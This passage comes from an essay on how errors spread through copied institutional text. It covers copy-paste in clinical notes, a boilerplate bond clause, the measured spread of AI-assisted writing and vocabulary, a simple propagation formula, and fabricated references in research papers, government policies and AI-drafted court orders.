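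Templates can account for more text than copying does. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* reports that at one academic medical centre in 2018, 56% of the average outpatient note came from templates. Clinicians copied another 15% and typed the remaining 29%.

Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, checked copied text for errors in the intensive care unit of an academic medical centre. The share of copied text in notes by residents (doctors in specialist training) rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022, while the share they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%. A reviewer compared the copied passages in 173 notes with test results, medication records and signed orders, and found 521 errors in 149 of the notes. One note contained the phrase "no new imaging", copied from two days earlier,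 although the patient had had two scans in the previous 24 hours. In 18 notes, the physical examination section was entirely another author's text.

The reviewer didn't check the typed text, so the study can't show that copying causes more errors than typing. Most of the 521 errors were omissions, and neither omissions nor total errors rose with the proportion of copied text. Only outdated statements did, and the correlation was weak. Copying should produce this kind of error, because a doctor's sentence can become outdated before a colleague copies it.

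### A contract clause that outlived its meaning

Lawyers have a stronger reason than doctors to check what they copy, because a court may enforce every word. Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott's *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* (2013) examines the *pari passu* (Latin for "with equal step") clause, which lawyers had copied from one government bond contract to the next for decades. It promises that a bond will rank equally with the borrower's other debts. When a company goes bankrupt, ranking determines who gets paid first. Countries have no bankruptcy court, so the clause's effect in their contracts was unclear, and lawyers gave Gulati and Scott conflicting accounts of why it was there.

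In 2000, an investment fund that had refused to join a restructuring of Peru's debt argued in a Belgian court that a clause in the debt contract barred Peru from paying its other creditors without also paying the fund. Most specialists thought this interpretation was wrong, but the court accepted it and Peru settled. Lawyers now knew the clause was dangerous and could have clarified it in the next contract. Gulati and Scott reviewed more than a thousand sovereign debt contracts and found almost no attempt to clarify it in the years that followed.

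Some lawyers feared that new wording would alarm investors or imply that the old wording meant what the court had said. Gulati and Scott put more of the blame on how large law firms work. The firms earn money from a high volume of standard deals. A lawyer who redesigns a clause bears the cost and the risk, while every competitor can copy the result for free.

The clause eventually changed. After American courts had used it against Argentina, which defaulted again in 2014, an association of banks and investors published replacement wording. Lawyers' habit of copying helped spread this correction to new bonds. The old wording remained in bonds that governments had already sold, where it could stay in force for decades.

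### How much institutional writing AI assists

These cases show that people copy faults without AI. AI's contribution depends partly on how much official text it now helps to write. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated the share of sentences that a model had written or substantially changed in consumer complaints, corporate press releases, job postings and United Nations press releases. The method works on large collections of text and can't identify individual documents. It slightly overestimated the share of AI text in test mixtures where that share was known. A UN collection with 10% AI text came out at 13.1%, which suggests that the UN figure in the table below should be closer to 11%. However, the method misses AI text that people have edited heavily.

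Researchers have since studied documents closer to government. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran about 3,000 American and Chinese documents through Pangram, a commercial AI detector whose maker helped fund the work. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained their own detector for written statements in the UK Parliament and motions by members of the Swedish Parliament. None of the texts disclosed AI use.

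*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimates the share of papers written with AI assistance from the frequency of words that models favour, such as "these". Based on the trend before ChatGPT, 33% of abstracts in December 2025 would have contained "these", but 50% did. If every AI-assisted abstract contained the word, the increase would mean that 25% of abstracts were AI-assisted (the 17-point rise divided by the 67% of abstracts expected not to contain it). Some assisted abstracts don't contain it, so 25% is a minimum. Combining many favoured words raises the estimate to 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers.

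| Text | Latest period | What the researchers estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the US consumer finance regulator | August 2024 | Share of sentences | 17.7% |
| Corporate press releases on two services | September 2024 | Share of sentences | 16.5% and 23.8% |
| Job postings by small firms | October 2023 | Share of sentences | Just under 10% |
| United Nations press releases | July to September 2024 | Share of sentences | 13.7% |
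| US and Chinese government documents | January to April 2026 | Average share of each document | 5% and 7% |
| UK statements and Swedish motions | 2026 and 2025–26 | Share of texts flagged as a whole | 2.1% and 6.5% |
| Open-access biomedical papers | December 2025 | Share of papers with any sign of AI | 89% |

The rows are not directly comparable. The 89% includes every paper that AI helped with, even in part. In random 255-word passages, the estimate falls to 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. Suvanto and colleagues' figures for whole texts leave out many texts with only a few AI-written paragraphs. When they looked for at least one AI-written paragraph, the UK figure rose to 15.5%, but the same test wrongly flagged 2.4% of statements from 2021.

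The evidence is weakest for texts that people follow as instructions, which matter most here. Press releases are public, but few people use them that way. Atkinson and O'Bryan found no AI signal in documents about AI in the Federal Register, where American agencies publish their rules. China's internet regulator, which writes rules, had the highest score, 13%, but independent evidence on how well the detector works in Chinese is limited. None of these studies measured how many templates or internal policies began as AI drafts, or how often people copied them afterwards.

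### How favoured words spread

The words that a model overuses are easier to track than its errors, because researchers can count them in millions of texts. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, searched 15 million abstracts for words that had suddenly become more common. In 2024, "delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected from earlier trends, and "underscores" nearly 14 times as often. Almost all the words that surged that year were matters of style, whereas those that surged during the pandemic were about the subject, such as "remdesivir". *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found the same trend in news writing, including in languages other than English, though the increase was smaller than in scientific English.

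Word counts can't show whether a person or an AI chose a word. A scientist may have pasted in an AI-written sentence containing "delves", or may have started using the word after reading it elsewhere. Kobak and colleagues say they can't distinguish these cases, but they suspect that picking up the word from reading is much rarer and slower. Holzwarth and colleagues add that some writers now avoid such words because they look like AI, and that it's unclear whether imitation or avoidance is stronger.

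Unscripted speech largely avoids this problem, since people rarely consult a chatbot while speaking. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), the podcast study mentioned earlier, found a moderate overall rise in 20 words that language models use unusually often, and no significant change in their synonyms. Fourteen of the 20 words became more common, and six, including "crucial", became less common.

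Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, used a far larger collection, since extended to April 2026. It contains 824,634 podcast episodes that passed a test for spontaneous conversation. For each word, they built a comparison from other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above its comparison between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, then later fell to 15% below it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed high.

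They also ran an experiment with 496 people that separates imitation from direct use more cleanly. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute break, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used its word in 58% of cases and the alternative in 23%, and only 15 participants had noticed the pattern. The effect was about as large as in studies of conversations between people. The experiment shows that people pick up a chatbot's words, but it took place in a single session, so it doesn't show how long they keep them. It also used ordinary words that took no effort to adopt.

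Encouragingly, use of "delve" began to fall around the time the word became known as a sign of AI writing, and newer OpenAI models also use it less. A five-year retention period isn't known as a sign of AI writing, and readers can't learn to avoid it by how it sounds.

### When a fault spreads and when it dies out

A simple calculation shows how copying and checking work together. Suppose that people would make *c* copies of each faulty document before somebody corrects it, and that whoever makes a copy has a chance *d* of catching the fault and fixing it. Each faulty document then leads on average to

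R = c(1 − d)

new faulty documents. If R is above 1, the number of faulty documents grows with each round of copying. If it's below 1, the fault eventually disappears. Epidemiologists use the same threshold for infections.

If *c* is 3, R falls below 1 only when copiers catch more than two thirds of faults. If they catch 14%, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command, R is 3 × 0.86 = 2.58, and one faulty policy leads to an average of about 114 new ones in the fifth round alone. If they catch about a third, the rate at which the physicians corrected faulty replies, R is 2. If they catch 80%, about the rate at which Beck and colleagues' participants spotted misspelled values, R is 0.6, and one faulty policy leads to an average of 1.5 more in total.

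Reducing the number of copies works just as well. At a detection rate of 14%, a fault dies out if people make fewer than about 1.16 copies of each document before somebody corrects the fault. An office that checks badly but quickly tells its neighbours about mistakes might do less damage than a more careful office that never tells them. Nobody has measured the number of copies, *c*, for AI-drafted policies, so the value of 3 is only an illustration.

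The formula also treats all documents alike, but most policies are probably never copied, while a few are copied hundreds of times. Many faults will therefore die out by chance even if the average R is above 1. Procedia's authors removed the Van der Geer reference, or never included it, in more than 99.5% of nearly 85,000 papers. The series still produced more than 200 papers that cited it, because so many authors worked from similar templates. Those papers were probably seldom used as models themselves, so R was very high for the template and close to zero for the papers. When faults spread this way, correcting the template does more good than training every author to check for them.

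Copiers' checks aren't independent either. If the first clerk misses the mistaken five-year period because the sentence looks right, the next clerk will probably miss it for the same reason, and *d* will be lower for that fault than for a typing error. The formula also leaves out the time between copies, the limited number of offices that could adopt the policy, and errors that arise without copying. A model that wrote "five" for one town may write it for another where nobody has seen the first policy.

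The calculation also applies to useful wording. Clerks have no reason to remove the clause that protects files during a lawsuit, so its *d* is close to zero and its R is close to 3. Without checks, a wrong retention period in the same policy would spread just as fast.

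## Fabricated sources in policies and research papers

A fabricated reference, which is a citation to a work or court case that doesn't exist, is easier to trace from one document to the next than a wrong retention period. If two towns both keep complaint files for five years, the second may have copied the first, or both may be following a regulation that requires five. But a fabricated reference has no real source, so every appearance is either an invention or a copy of one. This is why Harzing could trace the Van der Geer reference back to a conference template.

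Researchers used errors to trace copied citations before language models existed. In *Read Before You Cite!* (2003), Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury found 196 misprints in about 4,300 citations of one well-known paper. Only 45 were distinct, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. Two people rarely mistype a number in the same way, so most people who misprinted the reference had probably copied it from someone else's list. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Tay cites Simkin and Roychowdhury's estimate that only about 20% of authors read the papers they cite.

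Language models weaken this reasoning, because two people who ask a model similar questions may get the same invented reference without either having seen the other's work. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe how a model builds such a reference from author names, title words and journal names that often occur together in a field. They asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science, and the share that were fabricated ranged from 14% to 95% depending on the model. A fabricated reference that appears in two works therefore proves that both authors failed to check it, but not that one copied the other.

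### "Education governance and datafication"

Ben Williamson studies how governments use data in education and edits an academic journal. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) describes a manuscript he received in December 2025. It cited a 2021 article attributed to him, "Education governance and datafication", on pages 279–296 of the *European Educational Research Journal*. He had written for that journal and worked on all the subjects in the title, but he had never written the article.

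He searched for the title and found another version of the reference, which listed Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva as authors and placed the article on pages 3515–3531 of *Education and Information Technologies* in 2022. The two had written together before, but they had not written this article or anything else together for that journal.

According to Tay, Google Scholar had an entry for the article with 43 citations. The site creates such entries when it can't match a reference in a bibliography to a document. This is helpful for real works that exist only in print, but it also gives an invented article a record and a citation count. An author who looks up a doubtful reference may find the entry and stop checking.

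Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, which can search the web, to find the article. It wrongly reported that the article existed and pointed to a page from another journal that only cited it. The paid version sometimes identified the reference as fake because it found a social media post exposing it, but its answer depended on how Tay worded the question.

Nobody knows where the reference began. Some of the papers that cite it are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so Tay thinks a person may have created it by merging two real publications. Williamson and Piattoeva published on related subjects in 2019 and 2020. But Tay also warns that the citing papers come from very poor sources whose dates may be wrong. A 2019 paper could hardly have cited an article dated 2022, so any early papers must have used a different version of the reference.

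### Copying or repeated invention

Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a later study of this reference that examined 137 papers found through Google and Google Scholar. The fabricated references recombined real authors, journals, dates and keywords, and nearly 30% of cases were duplicates. Simkin and Roychowdhury's reasoning would attribute at most about 30% of the cases to exact copying and the rest to separate inventions.

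That estimate could be too high, because separate answers from a model can match. Suppose a model always produces the same title and authors, but chooses evenly among five journals, four years and 50 page ranges. Two separate answers would then match in every detail once in 1,000 times, and nearly every duplicate would be a copy. If the model instead gives one complete version half the time, two separate answers will both be that version a quarter of the time, with no copying. We therefore can't tell how many duplicates are copies without knowing how varied the model's answers are.

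The estimate could also be too low. An author might find the title in Google Scholar and ask a model to fill in the missing details, which would produce a new version of a copied reference.

The study offers some direct evidence that models can supply the reference. It examined ten AI-generated essays on datafication and school governance, in which 9.2% of the references were fabricated, and one of these exactly matched the most common version. The model could still have copied it from a paper that cited the article, since current models can search the web. The study also reports ChatGPT 5-mini's account of how it generates citations, which is that it rebuilds plausible references from learned patterns. This account is probably right, but it is weak evidence because it is generated text too.

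Williamson is the kind of author a model would be expected to name. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that when fabricated references name real researchers, those researchers have 68.8% more publications than the researchers named in comparable real references. The title attributed to Williamson is also just three of his subjects in a row.

Models may have learned the reference from papers in their training data. Tay considers this unlikely because any one error makes up a tiny part of the data, but he knows of no study that has tested it. One could test it by taking a model whose training data ended before the reference first appeared and asking it thousands of times, without web access, for sources on the subject. If the exact version still came up, repeated invention would be enough to explain the duplicates. Until somebody does this, the variety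 of versions suggests that repeated invention accounts for most of the cases, while the 43 citations and ChatGPT's mistaken confirmation make it very likely that some authors copied the reference.

### How common fabricated references are

*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports an analysis by *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software. They randomly sampled more than 4,000 publications from 2025, spread evenly across five large publishers. The software ranked the publications by how suspicious their references looked, and the journalists checked the top 100 by hand. Sixty-five of these had at least one reference to a publication that did not seem to exist.

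That is about 1.6% of the sample. If the same rate held for all of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference. This estimate is rough because the five publishers don't represent all of scholarship. It is probably too low, because the journalists didn't check a few hundred other publications that carried some risk of invalid references, and because small publishers have less money for screening. Screening seems to help, since Grounded AI finds about ten times as many suspect references in submitted manuscripts as in published work. Alison Johnston, an editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references.

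Computer scientists have checked their own field more closely. Xu and colleagues examined 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from conferences on AI and computer security. They confirmed 739 invalid references in 604 papers. In 2025, 1.61% of papers had at least one, compared with an average of 0.89% from 2020 to 2024. Some of those earlier years predate ChatGPT, so authors were already citing works that nobody could find. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) covers nearly 18,000 papers from three other conferences, where the share rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025, according to Naddaf and Quill.

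The numbers are smaller in research on computing education. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted only references with demonstrably made-up details, such as a page number on which no paper begins. It found 30 in 14 papers, all recent, including 7 in one paper. At SIGCSE TS, a conference in the field, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

Zhao and colleagues took 111 million references from four large collections of papers and looked up each title in academic databases. Some real works always fail to match because of odd formatting or gaps in the databases, but this failure rate was stable until late 2022. They attributed any later increase to fabricated references. They estimated that there were 146,932 fabricated references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued for the rest of the year. In August, an estimated 0.2% to 0.4% of references were fabricated in three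 of the collections, and 1.9% in SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law.

Most of the increase came from papers with one or a few fabricated references among many real ones. This pattern is consistent with authors accepting a model's suggestions and checking only some of them, and it means that catching a few careless people is unlikely to solve the problem. The increase was also larger in papers whose abstracts showed stronger signs of AI writing.

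A stricter count gives a much lower rate. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes Topaz and colleagues' audit of biomedical papers, which identified 4,406 fabricated references among 97.1 million. That is about one in 22,000, compared with Zhao and colleagues' estimate of about one in 370 for biomedical papers in August 2025. Some of the difference arises because the audit includes papers from before the sharp rise in mid-2024. The rest is probably because the audit identified individual fabrications, while Zhao and colleagues estimated an excess. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, Topaz and colleagues also mention other possible causes of the rise, including more activity by paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of fake papers.

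### What detectors miss and what they wrongly flag

Software that looks for fabricated references also flags many real ones. Xu and colleagues' tool flagged 2,530 references, and 16 people spent about a month checking them. They confirmed that 739 were invalid and the other 71% were not. *Testing Our Foundations* began with 464 candidates and confirmed 30, although it deliberately left out doubtful cases. Even among the 100 most suspicious publications in the *Nature* analysis, 22 had only genuine references, and the journalists couldn't settle another 13. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a re-audit of survey papers about AI, examines the same problem.

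The share of false alarms is high because fabricated references are rare. Suppose a tool checks a million references, of which 3,000 are fabricated. If it catches all 3,000 and wrongly flags just 1% of the real ones, it will still flag about 9,970 real references, and only 23% of its warnings will be correct. The databases are more likely to be missing non-English journals, older books and government reports, so an editor who trusts the tool without checking would be unfair to authors who cite them.

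Copying causes the opposite mistake, in which a fabricated reference is counted as real. Zhao and colleagues accept a reference as real if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited a work with the same title. This is sensible for real works that the databases lack, but "Education governance and datafication" could pass the test too. The more often authors copy a fabricated reference, the more likely it is to pass, so the totals are least reliable for the most widely copied fabrications, which matter most here. Zhao and colleagues looked for such cases and found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar that exist only as citations in other papers.

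Human reviewers catch few fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) to their published journal versions and found that about 85% of the fabricated references were still there. In Xu and colleagues' survey of 94 researchers, 41.5% of authors admitted to pasting ready-made references into their papers without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly. This is partly understandable, since a paper may have 50 references and reviewers aren't paid to look them up.

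Editors can make the same mistake in their own writing. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* found that at least nine of the 31 references in an editorial in the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* were wrong. Some cited articles that did not exist, and others named the wrong journal or authors. The publisher later withdrew the editorial because the editors couldn't explain the errors, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors for fake references* (2026).

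### A US grant policy with missing studies

A fabricated reference in a research paper mostly wastes readers' time, but one in an official document can help justify a rule that people must follow. On 23 June 2026, the US health department published two solicitations for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Applicants had to teach "body literacy", which the department defined as the ability to understand how the body functions in a state of health. The department asserted that girls who learn it are much more likely to remain abstinent, and cited journal articles as support.

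Two counties and two organisations that work in sex education sued. Their lawyers, some of them from the advocacy group Public Citizen, looked for the articles. Public Citizen's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion* (2026) argues that several of the articles appeared not to exist, and that articles with similar titles in other journals did not support the assertion.

The judge largely agreed. He found that, of seven cited articles, two appeared to be entirely made up and three others were not in the journals named, according to HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now after judge finds HHS used fake* (2026). He called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". That is an inference from the errors, and the department did not answer a newspaper's request for comment. On 19 August, Cooper's *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026)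 barred the department from applying its policy until he makes a final ruling.

The missing articles were only one of the judge's reasons for blocking the policy. In passages quoted in Public Citizen's *Court Blocks Trump-Vance Administration’s Unlawful Overhaul of Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program*, he also wrote that Congress had wanted to fund a range of methods and that teaching abstinence alone is generally ineffective. He might well have blocked it even if every reference had been real.

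By then, the policy had been in force for about eight weeks. Three days after publishing the solicitations, the department had cancelled nearly all the existing grants, and one of the organisations had announced ten layoffs. The judge did not order the department to restore the grants, because he was unsure whether his court had the power to, according to K-12 Dive. The department had cancelled them because of its new priorities, so the fabricated articles did not cause the layoffs. The articles made a policy the department already wanted look better supported than it was, but deleting the references would have left every condition in place.

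### Other government and consultancy reports

In April 2026, South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the country's draft AI policy after the news site News24 reported that the draft's reference list included articles that did not exist. The cabinet had already approved the draft for public comment. Malatsi said the most plausible explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated references without checking them.

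In 2025, two government reports by the consulting firm Deloitte were found to contain false references. Australia's employment department had paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises people on unemployment benefits. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited academic work that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, and returned part of its fee. In Canada, a news site called *The Independent* found false references in a health workforce plan that Deloitte had written for Newfoundland and Labrador. Deloitte said it had used AI for a small number of the references but not to write the plan.

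In May 2025, the White House published an assessment of children's health that cited several nonexistent studies. HealthDay reported that the first version had 522 scientific footnotes, at least 21 of them with dead links. A dead link alone is weak evidence of fabrication, because real pages also move or disappear.

| Document | Who approved it | Whether it took effect | Who found the problem | Use of AI |
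|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's draft AI policy | Cabinet, for public comment | No | Journalists | Inferred by the minister |
| US grant solicitations | Health department | Yes, until a judge blocked the policy | Opponents in a lawsuit | Inferred by the judge |
| US assessment of children's health | A commission led by the health secretary | It set no rules, but a government strategy followed | Journalists | Inferred by journalists |
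| Australian review of benefit penalties | Employment department, which published it | Advisory, with the same recommendations after correction | An academic | Admitted in the corrected version |
| Newfoundland and Labrador health plan | Provincial government, which released it | Advisory | Journalists | Admitted for some references |

In each of these cases, someone outside the office that approved the document found the problem, so approval by a cabinet or department doesn't guarantee that anyone looked up the sources. Officials may catch other fabricated references, but a reference they remove before publication leaves no public trace. The outsiders who checked the sources had a reason to, such as a lawsuit to win or expert knowledge of the subject, and a dull report that nobody opposes may never get such a reader.

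No other official document is known to have copied the fabricated references from any of the five. The five are evidence that such references get through approval, but the Williamson case is better evidence of what happens afterwards.

### Drafting regulations with AI

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Its general counsel told colleagues that the rules only had to be "good enough", not perfect. According to the report, the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. Employees worried about errors because the department's rules cover the safety of aircraft, cars and pipelines.

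Other officials have used AI to decide which rules to remove. In July 2025, *The Washington Post* described a tool built by the Trump administration's cost-cutting team that looks for regulations the law does not require. The US housing department had used it to review more than 1,000 sections of its regulations, and an employee said the tool had misread the law in several places. A rule removed by mistake would be harder to notice later than a fabricated reference, because readers would see only the rules that remained.

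These reports describe plans and drafts, and neither identifies a regulation in force that contains an AI error. Atkinson and O'Bryan's clean result for the Federal Register covered only documents about AI, so it doesn't show whether other rules contain such errors.

A US agency must usually publish a proposed regulation and consider public comments before the rule takes effect, which gives opponents weeks to check its sources. The organisations suing the health department checked the policy's sources only after it was in force. The hypothetical housing office has no comment period, and its records policy cites no studies, so a suspicious reader would not find a citation to a nonexistent article that might make them question the five-year period.

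## Decisions that become precedents and training labels

In many American state courts, the judge reaches a decision and asks one side's lawyer, usually the winner's, to write it up as a proposed order. The judge can then rewrite the draft or sign it as it stands. The signature makes the lawyer's wording the court's own, and both sides have to obey it. Judges relied on this practice long before language models because it saves time and the lawyers know the case.

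Judges have signed orders that cite invented cases, even though the losing party has good reason to look those cases up. *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes the first such order its author had seen, after what were probably hundreds of filings with invented citations.

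### Shahid v. Esaam

That order came from a Georgia divorce case, whose facts the Court of Appeals of Georgia recounts in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025). In April 2022, Sufyan Esaam filed for divorce and notified his wife, Nimat Shahid, by publication, which means printing a notice instead of delivering the papers to her. The court granted the divorce in July. In October 2023, Shahid asked the court to reopen the case. She said she had moved to Texas after the couple separated and that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her.

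Esaam's lawyer filed a response that cited seven cases, none of which appears to exist. The judge refused to reopen the divorce, in an order that cited two of the seven as legal support. The judge signed the order in May 2024, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AI use in Georgia courts brings harsh consequences* (2025). The order named Esaam's lawyer as the person who prepared it, but the appeals court did not determine who or what had added the two cases and could only speculate that the lawyer had used AI.

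Shahid appealed and pointed out that the two cases were fictitious. The lawyer's reply did not address this. Of its 15 citations, seven were to more nonexistent cases and four were to real cases on unrelated subjects. The lawyer cited one of the invented cases to support a request that Shahid pay the legal costs of the appeal, although Georgia's courts had ruled out such awards for more than 30 years.

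On 30 June 2025, the appeals court vacated the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. It also fined the lawyer $2,500, the most its rules allow. It did not decide whether Esaam had searched properly for his wife, so the new hearing could still end the same way. Removing two invented cases took about 13 months, even though the other side had noticed them.

Shahid nearly lost because she had not given the appeals court a transcript of the original hearing. Without one, an appeals court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. The court set this presumption aside because the error was obvious from the order itself. It might not have done so if the judge had instead misunderstood a real case.

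### Two more orders from Georgia

A second Georgia order concerned a murder conviction. Hannah Payne, who is serving life in prison plus 13 years, asked for a new trial, and the trial court refused in September 2025 in an order largely written by a prosecutor. In *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026), the Supreme Court of Georgia lists nine citations in the order to cases that either don't exist or don't support the point, and two more in a footnote. The prosecutor admitted that she had used AI to draft her briefs and the proposed order and had not checked the citations.

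Payne's lawyer, who represented the other side, told the justices that he had not noticed the false citations, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). The trial judge seems to have edited the draft, since Law & Crime reports that the proposed order was 37 pages long and the signed one was 33, though some of the difference could be formatting. If the judge did cut four pages, the false citations survived the editing, much as errors survived in the replies that physicians edited in Biro and colleagues' simulation.

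On 5 May 2026, the justices vacated the order and suspended the prosecutor from practising before them for six months. They also barred both sides' lawyers from drafting the replacement, so the trial court must write this one itself. Payne's conviction stands for now, and the justices have not yet considered the substance of her appeal.

Five weeks later, in *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, the Court of Appeals of Georgia found another faulty order, this one drafted by the plaintiffs' lawyer. The plaintiffs, three Black former principals, had sued the school district for race discrimination. The court, quoted by Berman (2026) in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, said the order relied on at least one invented case, misquoted real cases, applied federal law where Georgia law governed, ignored binding Georgia precedent and confused constitutional claims with employment discrimination.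 It overturned the order and held that the district was immune from some of the principals' claims, Elletson (2026) reports in *Appeals Panel Flags AI Concerns As It Reverses Lower Court*.

Checking that every cited case exists would miss most of the faults in that list. To notice that an order ignores a binding precedent, a judge has to know the precedent or look for it. Invented cases may therefore be the easiest part of the problem for courts to find, but other faults may change results more often.

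### When a court finds the error and leaves it in place

In *Torres Campos v. Munoz* (2026), the California Court of Appeal agreed that an order relied on invented cases but upheld the order. Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody of a dog after he and Leslie Ann Munoz separated. A friend had sent Munoz an article from Reddit that described a landmark ruling, *Marriage of Twigg*, on the emotional well-being of the people in a custody dispute. No such ruling exists. Munoz cited it in her statement to the court, and her lawyer cited it in a letter along with a second case, *Marriage of Teegarden*, which was also not real as cited.

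The family court ruled for Munoz in September 2024 and asked Torres's lawyer, whose side had lost, to write the order. She had the strongest reason to question the citations, but she cited both cases without looking them up, and the court signed the order.

When Torres appealed, Munoz's lawyer cited the two cases again. Torres's side then told the appeals court, for the first time, that the cases were invented. Munoz's lawyer replied that both were valid and supplied a date and two more references for *Twigg*, all fictitious. She later conceded that AI tools might have produced some of this. She said she had not checked *Twigg* before citing it on appeal because it was in the family court's official record and she had assumed that the citations "had already been vetted", but her own side had put the case into that record. Nobody established whether the Reddit author or a model had invented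 *Twigg*.

The appeals court held that a judge who relies on fictional cases misuses the court's discretion, so the family court had erred. But it also held that Torres had forfeited the right to complain, because his own lawyer had drafted the order and had not objected before the judge signed it. It fined Munoz's lawyer $5,000 and left the order in force.

The forfeiture rule is useful because it makes people report mistakes while the trial judge can still fix them easily, and it stops a party from keeping quiet about an error in order to use it on appeal after losing. The court could have made an exception but declined because that would have excused Torres's lawyer from her own duty to check. ABA Journal covers the ruling alongside other cases in which courts have faulted lawyers for failing to spot the other side's fabrications.

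Torres also wanted the court to adopt a new test for pet custody. That argument failed because he had provided no record of the hearing, an omission that had also threatened Shahid's appeal. Rules like these determine who may complain, when, and with what evidence, and they can leave an error in force even after every judge involved has recognised it.

### Whether invented cases spread to other courts

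A ruling becomes a precedent when later courts follow it, so the worst outcome would be a second court relying on an invented case because the first court had cited it. None of these rulings describes this happening, and there appears to be no documented example. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since a court that copied an invented case without noticing would leave no sign of a problem. The number of copies (*c* in the earlier calculation) is still probably low, because the orders came from trial courts, whose rulings generally don't bind other judges, and few people apart from the parties read them.

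In the documented examples, courts cite earlier corrections. The California court cited *Shahid* as an example of how invented cases make review impossible, and the Georgia court cited *Payne* in *Henry County Schools*. These are appeals court opinions, which other courts read and follow.

The corrections also repeat the invented names. The opinion in *Shahid* has an appendix that lists 12 fictitious cases with volume and page numbers, so a search for one of them now leads to a genuine ruling. A lawyer who reads the appendix will see that the cases are fake, but someone who sees only the search result might not, as with the Google Scholar entry for "Education governance and datafication". UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how legal databases represent such invented cases. Their number is growing, and by the start of June 2026 a public database had recorded 1,058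 American cases involving improper use of AI in court filings.

### Police advice on a football match

An administrative decision usually has no opposing lawyer. Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters could not attend their team's match against the English football club Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. The city council had acted on the advice of its safety advisory group, in which officials, police and others discuss the risks of an event. The group had relied mainly on West Midlands Police.

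Some of what the police told the group came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The best-known error is in a written report of 24 October, which said Maccabi's most recent UK match was against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. No such match took place. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter to the home secretary, lists this among eight inaccuracies in the report. Someone at the force told Cooke, then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, in an interview that the match was an AI hallucination.

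The invented match can't have caused the original ban, because the group had already advised the ban on 16 October, but other AI output came before that advice. On 9 October, the group's chair had asked the police for a clearer rationale, and a senior officer replied the next day with a letter about disorder at Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in 2024. Some of the questionable information in that letter came from an AI search, according to *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Home Affairs Committee.

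People made many of the errors without AI, or made them worse. The October report said that 5,000 Dutch officers were on duty in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. The report also said that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river. The Dutch police knew of one person in the water, a Maccabi supporter who had apparently been thrown into a canal. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had led the police to give too much weight to whatever fitted their existing view. A false claim that supported the ban therefore had a good chance of being accepted, whether it came from a model or an officer.

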